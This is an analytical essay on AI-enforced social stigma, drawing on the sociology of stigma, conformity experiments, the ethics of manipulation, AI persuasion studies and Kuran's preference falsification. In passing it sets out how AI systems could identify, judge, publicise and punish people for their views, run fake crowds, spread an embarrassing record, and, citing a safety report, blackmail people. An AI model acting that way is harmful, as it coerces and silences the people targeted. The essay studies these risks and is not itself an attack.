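# AI-Enforced Social Stigma: Controlling Opinion by Social Pressure Instead of False Belief

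## Stigma, private opinion and public opinion

Social stigma is a mark of disgrace attached to a person or a view, and those who bear it lose standing, company or opportunities. Sociologists have mostly studied it in people with illnesses, disabilities and other devalued traits. Opinions can also be stigmatized, which gives people who hold them a reason to keep quiet whether or not the opinions are true. Stigma is AI-enforced when an AI system helps find, judge or punish people who hold or voice a view. Most of the theory is older than AI, and some dates from the seventeenth century.

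Suppose an analyst at a software company has good evidence that her department's favourite product is losing customers. At the monthly meeting, the head of the department praises the product and asks whether anyone has concerns. The analyst remembers that after a colleague questioned an earlier launch, people began to call him negative, stopped asking him to lunch, and gave the next project to someone else. She says nothing. No one has deceived her about the product, and she still believes it is losing customers.

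Silence of this sort seems to be common, at least in offices. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees about raising concerns with their superiors. All were part-time MBA students who worked full-time in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, 34 of the 40 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, most often the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor. Milliken and colleagues report that the most frequent reason was fear that others would view or label them negatively and that relationships they valued would suffer. The rate among 40 business students cannot be generalised to all workers, but the finding is consistent with a larger survey of 845 line managers. Only 29 per cent of the first-level supervisors in that survey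 thought that their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly, according to NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*.

Besides fear, a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in employees' silence. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found this in a laboratory experiment and two surveys of employees, described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. Someone who expects nothing to change can keep quiet without being afraid of anybody. In practice, the two motives mix. Frances Milliken and Larisa Tatge quote an IT worker who raised a concern about company policies and was told to "shut up" and that they were becoming a troublemaker. Unable to risk the job, the worker dropped the matter and became, in their own words, a "yes-man".

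### What stigma is

The sociology of stigma is largely about how labels such as "troublemaker" affect the people given them. Erving Goffman, in *Stigma* (1963), traced the word to the Greeks, who cut or burnt signs into the body to show that the bearer was a slave, a criminal or a traitor. The word now refers more to the disgrace than to the mark on the body. Goffman used it for an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", but added that the same attribute can discredit one person and be ordinary in another. In some jobs, people without a degree hide that fact, while in others the few graduates hide their degrees for fear of looking like failures. He also quotes a professional criminal who used to check that nobody he knew was watching before he went into a public library.

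Goffman also distinguished the *discredited*, who assume that others already know of the mark or can see it, from the *discreditable*, who assume that others do not know yet. Someone with an unpopular opinion usually starts out discreditable, because others cannot see an opinion and its holder has some choice about when to reveal it and to whom. Speaking at the meeting would make the analyst discredited, perhaps permanently.

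Later researchers often treated stigma as something inside the person who has it. Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, took that criticism seriously and built their definition around what other people do. Stigma exists, on their account, when several things happen together. The analyst's colleague, the one who questioned the launch, went through all of them:

- **Labelling.** People pick out one difference among many and name it. They call him negative.
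- **Stereotyping.** They connect the label to undesirable traits, so that a negative person must also be disloyal or hard to work with.
- **Separation.** They sort people into "us" and "them": those who believe in the product, and him.
- **Status loss.** He drops in the informal ranking. Others interrupt him more and take up his suggestions less.
- **Discrimination.** The next project goes to someone else.

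None of this amounts to stigma without power. Link and Phelan imagine patients in a psychiatric programme who call certain clinicians "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, avoid them and joke about them. The patients label, stereotype and separate the clinicians and treat them differently, but the clinicians do not become a stigmatised group, because the patients lack the power to do them serious harm. If labels and stereotypes were enough, lawyers and politicians would count as stigmatised too. Link and Phelan therefore ask whether people who might stigmatise others can get the wider culture to recognise the label and accept the stereotype, whether they can make the separation stick, and whether they control access to jobs, education, housing or health care. The answers, like stigma itself, are a matter of degree. Inside the building, the head of the analyst's department could answer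 yes to most of these questions, while staff who privately think the head a fool could not.

### How a view can carry stigma

Most of Link and Phelan's examples are conditions, such as schizophrenia or deafness, so applying their definition to opinions takes some justification. Goffman had already included beliefs in his account of stigma in passing, when he listed "treacherous and rigid beliefs" among what he called blemishes of character. He noted that people infer such blemishes from a known record, for instance of imprisonment, addiction or radical political behaviour. An opinion can serve as such a record, because listeners take it as evidence about the speaker. Goffman also observed that people tend to infer many other faults from one supposed fault.

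Link and Phelan summarise a 1987 experiment by Link and others that shows this effect of a label. Participants read about a person who was described, at random, as either a former mental patient or a former back-pain patient. The researchers also measured how dangerous each participant believed mental patients in general to be. This belief strongly predicted rejection of the person when he or she was labelled a former mental patient, but had no bearing on rejection when the label was back-pain patient. Participants already held the stereotype, and the label led them to apply it to a particular person. It is reasonable to infer, though the experiment did not test this, that a stigmatised opinion works in much the same way, so that once people have learned what sort of person says a certain thing, saying it is enough to earn the label.

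Stigma has a better chance of getting what the enforcer wants when it targets an opinion rather than an illness or disability, because shame can make a person stop saying something but can't make a deaf person hear. With opinions, it is also harder to tell stigma from ordinary disagreement. If the analyst's colleagues told her that her sample was too small, they would be criticising her argument, and she could answer with a larger sample. If they decided that only a disloyal person would have gathered the figures at all, a larger sample would make things worse for her. Many real cases fall between these two.

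### Private opinion and public opinion

The analyst's colleagues no longer hear what she thinks. *Private opinion* is what a person would say if no one could hold it against them, and *public opinion* is what people say when others can identify them. Everyday usage doesn't make this distinction, since newspapers use "public opinion" for whatever a population is believed to think.

Private and public opinion diverge because of *social sanctions*, which are penalties imposed by other people rather than the law, such as ridicule, shunning or a call for dismissal. An *enforcer* is any person or system that imposes them. *Self-censorship* is keeping silent about a view for fear of the consequences, and it can happen even when no enforcer acts. In the analyst's office, other people still keep quiet because of one man's bad year. Link and Phelan describe a close parallel in mental illness. People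 learn early in life how others regard mental patients, and those who later fall ill expect rejection and may avoid company before anyone rejects them. They can end up with smaller social networks and less income, even if no one around them has done anything that looks like discrimination.

People who stay silent also mislead one another. Suppose ten people sit at the table and seven of them privately, and correctly, doubt the product. Each of the seven hears the head of the department praise it, sees eight others raise no objection, and wrongly concludes that hardly anyone shares the doubt. This is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think.

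*Epistemic control* is power over what a group can come to know, discuss or believe. Censors and editors have it because of their jobs. The head of the analyst's department also has a good deal of it, perhaps without wanting or noticing it, because the figures are never presented and the company plans without them.

### Locke, Tocqueville and Mill

John Locke described this pressure in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), book II, chapter 28, sections 7 to 13. He wrote that people measure their conduct against the law of God, the law of the state and "the law of opinion or reputation", meaning the praise and blame that every society or club hands out by tacit consent. To the objection that private people have no authority to make a law and no means of enforcing one, Locke replied that people fear this law most. Sinners plan to make their peace with God later and criminals hope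 to escape punishment, he argued, but nobody who offends the company he keeps escapes its dislike, and scarcely one person in ten thousand can bear that for long. When people form a state, they give up the use of force against each other but keep the power to think well or ill of each other. Locke believed that esteem and blame mostly tracked real right and wrong, since people tend to praise what benefits them, so he did not present this law as a grievance.

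Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in *Democracy in America*, volume I (1835), part 2, chapter 7, that the majority in America "draws a formidable circle around thought" (translation reprinted in EDSITEment's *Tocqueville*, 2018). A writer is free within that circle and does not risk being burned at the stake if he steps outside it. But he then loses any prospect of a political career, and people who agreed with him before he published now keep their distance. Even those who believe him innocent abandon him, because others would shun them too. The threat of being shunned therefore deters possible allies as well as the writer, which helps explain how a view with many private supporters can appear to have none.

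Tocqueville thought that no king could manage this. A dissenter under an absolute monarch often has the people on his side, and one in a free European country can seek protection from the crown or the aristocracy. In America, Tocqueville saw only one source of favour. He was generalising from his travels and overstated the case when he declared that there was no freedom of mind in America. But his observation is still useful, because sanctions hurt most when everyone whose favour a person needs belongs to the same group, and least when someone shut out of one circle can find work and friends in another.

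John Stuart Mill argued in chapter 1 of *On Liberty* (1859) that society can enforce its own orders without the law, and that when it orders the wrong things it practises a social tyranny "more formidable than many kinds of political oppression". Its penalties are usually milder than the law's, he wrote, but they are harder to escape and reach further into daily life. In chapter 2, *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, he applied the word "stigma" to opinions, claiming that the chief harm of legal penalties for opinion had long been that they strengthened the social stigma. He also claimed, without giving figures, that the English were less willing to profess socially forbidden views than people in many other countries were to profess views that risked a trial.

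Mill wrote that exclusion from work is as effective as prison against anyone who depends on other people's goodwill for a living, while a person with a secure income risks only a bad reputation. The IT worker who could not afford to lose a job belongs to the first group. Mill accepted that opinion has to enforce some rules of conduct, so he wanted to limit the pressure rather than abolish it. Much of his argument for a limit is that silence harms knowledge.

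### The four steps of enforcement

In a club like Locke's, enforcement can take a single evening. The members hear the remark, dislike it, tell the friends who were absent, and stop inviting the speaker. In a large company, or among strangers, different people may carry out each of these steps.

| Step | What has to happen | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the speaker | Someone learns who holds the view, from a remark, a post or a message. | An AI system could search millions of messages and match unsigned writing to a likely author. |
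| Judging the speech | Someone decides that the words express the forbidden view, and are not a joke, a quotation or a question. | It could read every statement and score it against whatever rule its operator has written. |
| Publicising it | The people whose good opinion the speaker needs hear about it. | It could write accounts of the offence and send them to employers, colleagues and friends. |
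| Punishing it | Those people, or others, withdraw esteem, company or work. | It could post ridicule from many accounts, or mark the speaker down when an employer uses it to rank applicants. |

A failure at any step weakens the rest. Anonymity hides the speaker, and ambiguous wording makes his statement hard to judge. If nobody hears of the offence, the speaker keeps his friends and other people learn nothing from his case. The last step depends on power, which Link and Phelan's patients lacked when they labelled staff "pill pushers". Software that writes and distributes accusations could spread a label much further than those patients could, but it would not give anyone control over jobs or housing unless employers and landlords let it influence their decisions.

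A system that handled only one of the steps could still change what people say. If the analyst's company installed software that only found critical remarks in the office chat and forwarded them to the head of the department, people would still do the judging and punishing. But the analyst, who had already decided not to speak at the meeting, would now have to consider whether to mention her figures to a friend.

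## How social pressure differs from false belief

The analyst kept quiet at the meeting although she knew the product was doing badly. Someone could also have silenced her by putting doctored sales figures in her files. She would then have believed the product was doing well and would have had no concern to raise. The two cases would look the same to everyone else at the meeting.

The doctored figures would be *influence through belief*, which changes what people say or do by changing what they think is true about the matter. She actually kept quiet because of *influence through pressure*, which works by changing the social consequences of speaking or acting, whatever people think is true.

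A rough calculation shows the difference between social pressure and false belief. Suppose the analyst speaks only when V is greater than p × L, where V is the good she expects to do by speaking, p is the chance that others punish her for it, and L is what she would lose if they did. Let V be 10 and L be 100. If she puts the chance of punishment at 5 per cent, her expected loss is 5 and she speaks. After seeing what happened to her colleague, she puts it at 20 per cent, so her expected loss rises to 20 and she stays silent, although her opinion of the product hasn't changed. Doctored figures would instead lower V to zero without changing p or L, because she would believe the product was selling well and see no need for a warning. A sense of powerlessness, the other main motive for employees' silence, would also lower V.

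### Asch's lines

The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew a similar distinction in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). They defined informational social influence as influence to accept what another person says "as evidence about reality". Normative social influence is influence to meet other people's expectations, where meeting them brings warmer feelings and failing them brings estrangement. They wrote that the two usually occur together, but that a person can repeat what others believe while disbelieving it, or accept an opponent's facts without wanting to agree with him. Normative influence as they define it is a little wider than social pressure, because it also includes people's expectations of themselves.

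Deutsch and Gerard thought that earlier experimenters had failed to distinguish the two kinds of influence, calling both "group" influence. The best-known of those experiments were Solomon Asch's, which he described for a general audience in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). A student joined a group of apparent fellow volunteers, and each person in turn said aloud which of three lines matched a given line in length. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students he tested went along with the group on 36.8 per cent of those trials, although about a quarter of them never did. People who judged the lines alone made, on average, well under one error each.

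That figure does not show whether the students doubted their own eyes or feared looking foolish. As part of the research in his 1956 monograph, Asch therefore ran another version in which the student heard the others' answers but wrote his own privately. Conformity fell to about a third of its usual level. The student had the same information from the group as before, so most of the original effect must have come from having to disagree out loud. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*, Asch himself concluded that normative influence had a larger effect than informational influence.

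Deutsch and Gerard varied Asch's experiment further, with 101 psychology students at New York University. In the face-to-face version, three confederates gave wrong answers aloud, as in Asch's. In the anonymous version, four students separated by partitions answered by pressing buttons and saw what they took to be the others' answers as lights on a panel. An accomplice controlled those lights, and each student believed that he or she was Subject No. 3. Some students also wrote down their own judgement before seeing anyone else's. Every student went through the 18 trials twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory, and 24 of the 36 trials were rigged.

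| Situation | Written answer beforehand | Students | Mean errors in the group's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | None | 13 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | None | 13 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the best groups | None | 15 | 12.47 |
| Anonymous | On a pad that the student then erased | 11 | 3.90 |
| Anonymous | On a signed sheet for the experimenter | 13 | 1.38 |
| Face to face | On a signed sheet for the experimenter | 13 | 2.52 |

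Anonymity made less difference in this experiment than in Asch's written version. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to their procedure, because questionnaires showed that many students had not realised their answers were anonymous. The anonymous students still made more errors than people who judge alone, which Deutsch and Gerard attributed to informational influence. If three people with good eyesight disagree with you about a line, it is reasonable to look again. The two researchers pointed out that a measuring instrument that gave a different answer could have the same effect, even though nobody seeks an instrument's approval.

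The prize had the largest effect. Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the members of the five most accurate of twenty groups, and errors more than doubled, even though copying a wrong answer hurt the group's chances. Seven of the 15 students in this condition mentioned, without being asked, that they had felt an obligation to the others, while nobody in the condition without a prize did. Another explanation is that a prize for accuracy gave students more reason to trust the others' answers. Deutsch and Gerard had argued against this in advance, saying that the others seemed willing and able to judge correctly in both conditions, but their design cannot rule it out.

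Social pressure could also make people more independent. Students almost stopped copying the group when they had signed a sheet with their first judgement and knew that the experimenter would see it.

Asch's main result has held up. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 participants, placing each in a group with five confederates. They found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when they paid for correct answers. That drop suggests that some of the people who conformed could see the right answer and would give it if paid enough. When political statements replaced the lines, the rate of conformity was 38 per cent. This result is harder to interpret, because a political statement can't be checked the way a line's length can, and participants may have thought that the group could be right. FORRT's *Studies of independence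 and conformity*, a record of attempts to replicate Asch, lists another success from Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, where participants conformed on 35.4 per cent of the trials in which the confederates answered wrongly. The rate varies with place and time, and according to Macmillan it declined somewhat in North America after the 1950s.

### Manipulation as trickery and as pressure

Philosophers who study the ethics of manipulation draw a related distinction. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. Irving could exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, convince Tonya that her friends will scorn her if she refuses, or make it clear that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship. People would call all of these manipulation, though they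 work in different ways.

Noggle points out that nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail do not seem to involve any trick. When teenagers press a friend to smoke, the friend knows what they want and what will happen if he refuses. Such tactics are a problem for theories that define manipulation as hidden influence, and also for theories that treat it as trickery. In trickery theories, the manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the situation. Their model is Iago, who tricks Othello into unfounded jealousy.

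Other theories treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Noggle cites an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best choice but takes it to keep on good terms with the doctor. Most philosophers who write about such pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, so their view allows for trickery as another.

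In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle called it puzzling that things as different as pressure and trickery should both be forms of manipulation. According to the encyclopedia entry, the latest version of his answer is that both work by inducing a mistake. Victims of trickery adopt a faulty belief or feeling, while victims of manipulative pressure act against their own better judgement. This fits the teenager who smokes although he thinks it stupid, but it does not fit the analyst very well. If she needs her salary and her colleagues really would turn on her, silence may be her wisest choice rather than a mistake.

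Perhaps she faces something closer to coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whom Noggle also discusses, put the border between manipulation and coercion at incentives so strong that one could not expect any rational person to resist them. A few cold looks from others fall well below that border, while the loss of one's livelihood may fall above it. Influence through pressure therefore includes some manipulation and some coercion, but not manipulation that works purely by trickery.

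### Three tests

In practice, it is often unclear which kind of influence has led someone to fall silent or change sides. Three questions help to sort the cases:

- **Anonymity.** Would the person act differently if they were sure that nobody could trace the words to them?
- **Correction.** Would the effect end if they learned the true facts?
- **Truth.** Would the influence work just as well if everything the influencer said were true?

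Suppose Ruth plans to speak at a council meeting in favour of a homeless shelter on her street, and a neighbour wants to stop her. He could send her a fabricated statistic claiming that burglaries doubled around every such shelter in the country. He could post a true but embarrassing court record showing that a landlord once evicted her for unpaid rent. He could threaten to tell her employer, who hates controversy, that she is campaigning. Or he could run forty fake accounts in the names of local residents, all swearing never to speak again to anyone who supports the shelter. Any of these methods might keep Ruth away from the meeting.

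| Method | Would she still support the shelter on an anonymous form? | Would the true facts undo the effect? | Would it work with only true statements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated statistic | No, she now opposes it | Yes | No |
| Embarrassing disclosure | Yes | No, the record is accurate | Yes |
| Threat to tell her employer | Yes | No, if he means it | Yes |
| Invented crowd | Probably | Facts about the shelter would not, but facts about the accounts mostly would | No |

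The fabricated statistic influences Ruth through belief. It changes her mind about the shelter, and she keeps her new opinion in the voting booth and anywhere else no one can see her. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows the results of the correction and truth tests for this kind of influence. In the experiment, 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and it could substantially move people in either direction. Later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments for the conspiracy. When the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories.

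The disclosure and the threat, by contrast, don't change Ruth's view of the shelter, and she would still give it on an anonymous form. She has no error to correct. Her old eviction is irrelevant to whether the street should have a shelter, but it makes her reluctant to stand up in front of people who have read about it. The post can also affect those people's beliefs, since they learn something true about Ruth and may wrongly discount her argument because of it. So whether an act works through belief or pressure can depend on whom it influences.

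The truth test alone cannot separate belief from pressure, because honest arguments pass it too. If the neighbour sent Ruth sound evidence that another site would help more people, and she changed her mind, every statement would be true and no one would have pressured her. AI can also persuade people with mostly true statements. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot changed people's attitudes, and 95.7 per cent of its claims scored above the researchers' accuracy threshold. The anonymity test separates an honest argument from a threat, because someone convinced by an argument stays convinced when nobody is looking.

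Anonymity has limits as a test. People have to believe they are anonymous, and many of Deutsch and Gerard's students did not realise that they were. Anonymity also removes only the fear of being identified. The students competing for a group prize were behind partitions too, and they conformed more than anyone, apparently out of obligation to people who could not have singled them out. Pressure may also leave a habit. Students who began by judging from memory, a harder task on which it was easier to give in, made more errors over the two rounds combined than students who began with the lines in view (5.71 against 4.12). A person who conforms for long enough may come to hold the view sincerely, and answering anonymously will not then restore the old opinion.

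### The invented crowd

The neighbour's forty accounts are harder to classify. They resemble the fabricated statistic in that he deliberately gave Ruth a false belief, and learning the truth about the accounts would undo most of the harm. But the false belief is about her neighbours, and her opinion of the shelter hasn't changed. She stays at home because she expects to lose her friends, as she would if forty real residents had made the same promise.

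In the earlier arithmetic, a fabricated statistic lowers V, and a real crowd raises p, the chance of punishment. An invented crowd raises Ruth's estimate of p but not p itself, so the neighbour is using deception to put pressure on her. Noggle describes the same combination when he notes that someone who uses peer pressure might also exaggerate how strongly the target's peers will disapprove. He cites Patricia Greenspan's view that manipulation in general has "a foot in both" deception and coercion. He argues that this fails as a definition of all manipulation because pure cases of each exist. It does describe the invented crowd well.

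The earliest laboratory research on conformity already showed that invented crowds can influence people. Asch's confederates gave answers about the lines that none of them believed. Deutsch and Gerard used lights on a panel to represent the answers of other group members. Students who felt obliged to their group deferred to these answers, though none of its members had given them.

A crowd can also change what people believe. Ruth might reason that forty residents are unlikely to be wrong about their own street, begin to doubt the shelter, and oppose it even on an anonymous form. An observer could estimate the separate effects of pressure and persuasion by comparing what people say under their names with what they say anonymously, roughly as Asch did when he let students write their answers down.

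Exposing the fake crowd does less good if only one person hears of it. Suppose Ruth discovers that one man runs all forty accounts, but her neighbours don't know. They still believe that supporters of the shelter are outcasts, so some may avoid her or join in the abuse. Her fear of being shunned was groundless when the accounts appeared, but it is now justified. To undo the effect, someone has to tell the residents, and each has to know that the others have heard it too. This is one reason to worry about AI systems that can run such accounts cheaply.

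Pluralistic ignorance, like that of the seven silent doubters at the meeting, works similarly but involves no deceiver. Both problems have much the same remedy, which is reliable information about what other people think.

### Is pressure only belief about consequences?

A sceptic could object that social pressure also works through belief, because threats work only on people who believe them. If Ruth had never read the neighbour's message, or had taken it for a joke, she would have gone to the meeting. On this view, pressure is influence through beliefs about consequences and needs no separate category.

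The sceptic is right that social pressure has to work through people's expectations, which is why the definition of influence through belief is limited to beliefs about the matter in question. Dropping that limit would put people who are wrong about the world in the same category as people who are right about it, though the two groups need different kinds of help.

The analyst expects her colleagues to turn on her if she speaks. She has seen them do it, so her expectation is reasonable and probably true. Evidence can correct a false belief, but evidence about her office would only confirm that she should keep quiet. Changing what she says would require changing the consequences, for instance by letting staff submit figures anonymously, protecting people who report bad news from losing projects, or giving her a manager outside the department. None of these would help a person who believed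 doctored figures, because he would still submit the wrong conclusion.

Disclosure is another remedy that works differently against false belief and social pressure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them reduces persuasion. A blackmailer, by contrast, needs the victim to know what he intends. Telling employees that software reads their messages is fairer than hiding it, but may well make them more careful about what they write.

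The objection is strongest where people are wrong about the consequences. Some of the analyst's colleagues may overestimate the danger, and accurate information about how the company treats critics could be enough for them. The invented crowd is another case of this mistake. The right remedy therefore depends on whether the fear is justified. If it is, reassurance would lead those who believed it to speak up and suffer for it.

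### How far AI can persuade

Most experiments on AI influence have measured changes in belief. The largest effects come from conversations in which the AI argues openly for a position. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for time to research them, and could win cash prizes.

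The debaters moved attitudes 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, in which people were asked to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

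These are effects on private opinion, or close to it. The participants were talking to strangers and gave their ratings to researchers, so no one in the conversation could make them lose a friend or a job. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable, which would be surprising if people had only been polite to the researchers. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

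AI persuades much less outside openly persuasive conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of secret argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (21 points). Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that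 the strong effects found in studies have not appeared outside them.

Social pressure does not need a willing audience in the way persuasion does. Even if the analyst refuses to discuss the product with a chatbot, she will still notice who has lost a project. This does not mean AI pressure is stronger than AI persuasion, and neither team tried to measure whether it is.

Researchers who list the dangers of AI to knowledge have given pressure little separate attention. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review by 30 authors, names three primary mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation; cognitive offloading, in which people leave their thinking to AI; and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas people and AI systems draw on. It does not list social pressure separately. Social pressure could count as manipulation under the pressure theories that Noggle describes,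 and other surveys of the field classify it that way. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives peer pressure as an example of a manipulative strategy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes in its discussion of manipulation that AI agents could blackmail people.

This classification is acceptable as philosophy, but it can mislead people choosing safeguards. Instructing a model to state only accurate information worked well against the promotion of conspiracy theories, but it would not stop a model from finding Ruth's eviction record and sending it to everyone on her street.

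## Preference falsification: when people say what they do not think

At the next monthly meeting, the head of the department asks each person in turn whether the company should spend more on the product, so the analyst can no longer keep quiet. She says yes, although she would vote no in a secret ballot. Until now she has only censored herself, but this is *preference falsification*, which means publicly stating, because of social pressure, a preference or view that differs from one's private one. Her colleagues could only guess what her silence meant, but they will count her "yes" as support.

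The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" in 1987. His paper *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) used the idea to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everybody, including the people who led them. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) applied it much more widely.

### What a person weighs

In Kuran's theory, a person choosing what to say in public cares about what the group ends up doing, what others will think of her, and whether she is being sincere. If y is the position she takes, its value to her is

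U(y) = O(y) + R(y) + N(y)

O is the value of any outcome her words help bring about. R is the effect on her reputation, which can be a reward or a penalty. N is the value of sincerity, which is highest when y is the position she would take in a secret ballot.

At a table of ten, O can be large because one vote may settle the budget. In a country of millions, one person's words change almost nothing, so the 1989 paper leaves O out. But if citizens expect speaking to do no good, the smallest penalty should keep all of them quiet forever. N explains why some speak anyway. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran told Yascha Mounk that falsifying a preference burdens people, some more than others. He finds support for this in Iran. If the Shah's supporters had cared only about their reputations, they would all have deserted him as soon as the other side offered more. Many did,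 but some held out at great risk even after he had fallen.

The threshold follows from R and N. Suppose everyone has to side publicly with either the government or the opposition, and let S be the share who side with the opposition. People on the same side give each other company, support and a sense of importance, so a larger side has more to offer. Siding with the opposition therefore brings a reputational reward F(S), which rises with S, and siding with the government brings f(1 − S), which falls as S rises. Let c be how much more sincere a person feels on the opposition's side than on the government's. It is positive for those who privately want change and negative for those who privately prefer the government. A person joins the opposition when

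F(S) + c ≥ f(1 − S), which is the same as c ≥ f(1 − S) − F(S).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the reputational loss from dissenting. This loss shrinks as the opposition grows, so each person has a threshold, the lowest value of S at which she will switch.

Suppose F(S) is 10 × S and f(1 − S) is 10 × (1 − S). The net penalty for dissent is then 10 − 20 × S, and a person's threshold is (10 − c) / 20. Someone with a c of 10 speaks out even if no one else has. Someone with a c of 6 waits until 20 per cent of the population has spoken out, and someone with no preference, a c of 0, waits for 50 per cent. Someone with a c of −6 privately prefers the government but still deserts it once the opposition reaches 80 per cent.

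Kuran's model leaves out the option of staying silent. He assumes that people who support neither side gain no reputation from either, so everyone picks one. This assumption fits a one-party state that expects people to march in parades better than an office, where the analyst got through one meeting by saying nothing.

### From one dissenter to nine

In a 1991 article on Eastern Europe, Kuran illustrated the theory with ten people. Each will oppose the government openly once a certain percentage of the ten already does. These thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks out, which brings open opposition to 10 per cent. Everyone else has a threshold of at least 20 per cent, so nobody joins.

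Now suppose that an official insults one of the two people with a threshold of 20, or that she queues for hours and finds the shop empty. Her threshold drops to 10.

| Open opponents so far | Share of the ten | Next person's threshold | Does that person join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| 4 to 8 | 40% to 80% | The same as the share each time | Yes, one after another |
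| 9 | 90% | 100% | No |

Opposition grows from one person to nine, although only one of the ten people's thresholds has changed. The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46 per cent.

A much angrier population might not revolt. If the first person still has a threshold of 0 and the other nine all have thresholds of 20, the average threshold is only 18 per cent, but opposition stays at one because nobody else will join until 20 per cent have. Average discontent is therefore a poor predictor of revolt. Kuran cites a study by Snyder and Tilly which found that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 did not rise and fall with discontent.

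With the payoffs invented above, anyone whose threshold is below 50 privately wants change. Five of the ten people do, but before the bad day an observer would have seen only one openly opposing the government. Afterwards the observer would see nine, which is also misleading, because the people with thresholds of 60, 70 and 80 privately prefer the old government and have joined only because of the pressure to do so. Kuran uses such people to explain why revolutionary governments so often turn on their own supporters. The new rulers know how quickly the last government's support vanished, and they have good reason to suspect that some of their own supporters would rather have someone else in power. Iran's Islamic government, for example, executed or imprisoned thousands who had risked their lives in the demonstrations against the Shah.

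### Why nobody saw 1989 coming

A person may not know her own threshold for saying what she thinks until she reaches it, and she doesn't know the thresholds of strangers. A pollster who asks openly will hear the answer people give in public, which may differ from what they think.

At the beginning of 1989, the capitals of communist Eastern Europe were quiet, according to *The Curtain Rises*, in the Los Angeles Times. By the end of the year, communist parties had lost control of most of them. *Reagan and Gorbachev Didn't Tear Down the Berlin Wall*, in In These Times, gives the order of events. Hungarians marched in the spring, and the Polish union Solidarity won a newly liberalised election in the summer. East Germans opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November. Students in Prague demonstrated little more than a week later, and one-party rule in Czechoslovakia was over by the end of the month. *The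 year that changed everything* is by someone whose job was then to forecast events in the region, and who recalls that no one there saw the collapse coming.

In Kuran's framework, each protest that went unpunished made the next one less risky to join. On 9 October thousands of people gathered on Karl Marx Square in Leipzig. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* points out that no group had organised the gathering. The authorities did not try to break it up. Anyone who had stayed at home out of fear now knew that many others were willing to go and had come back safely.

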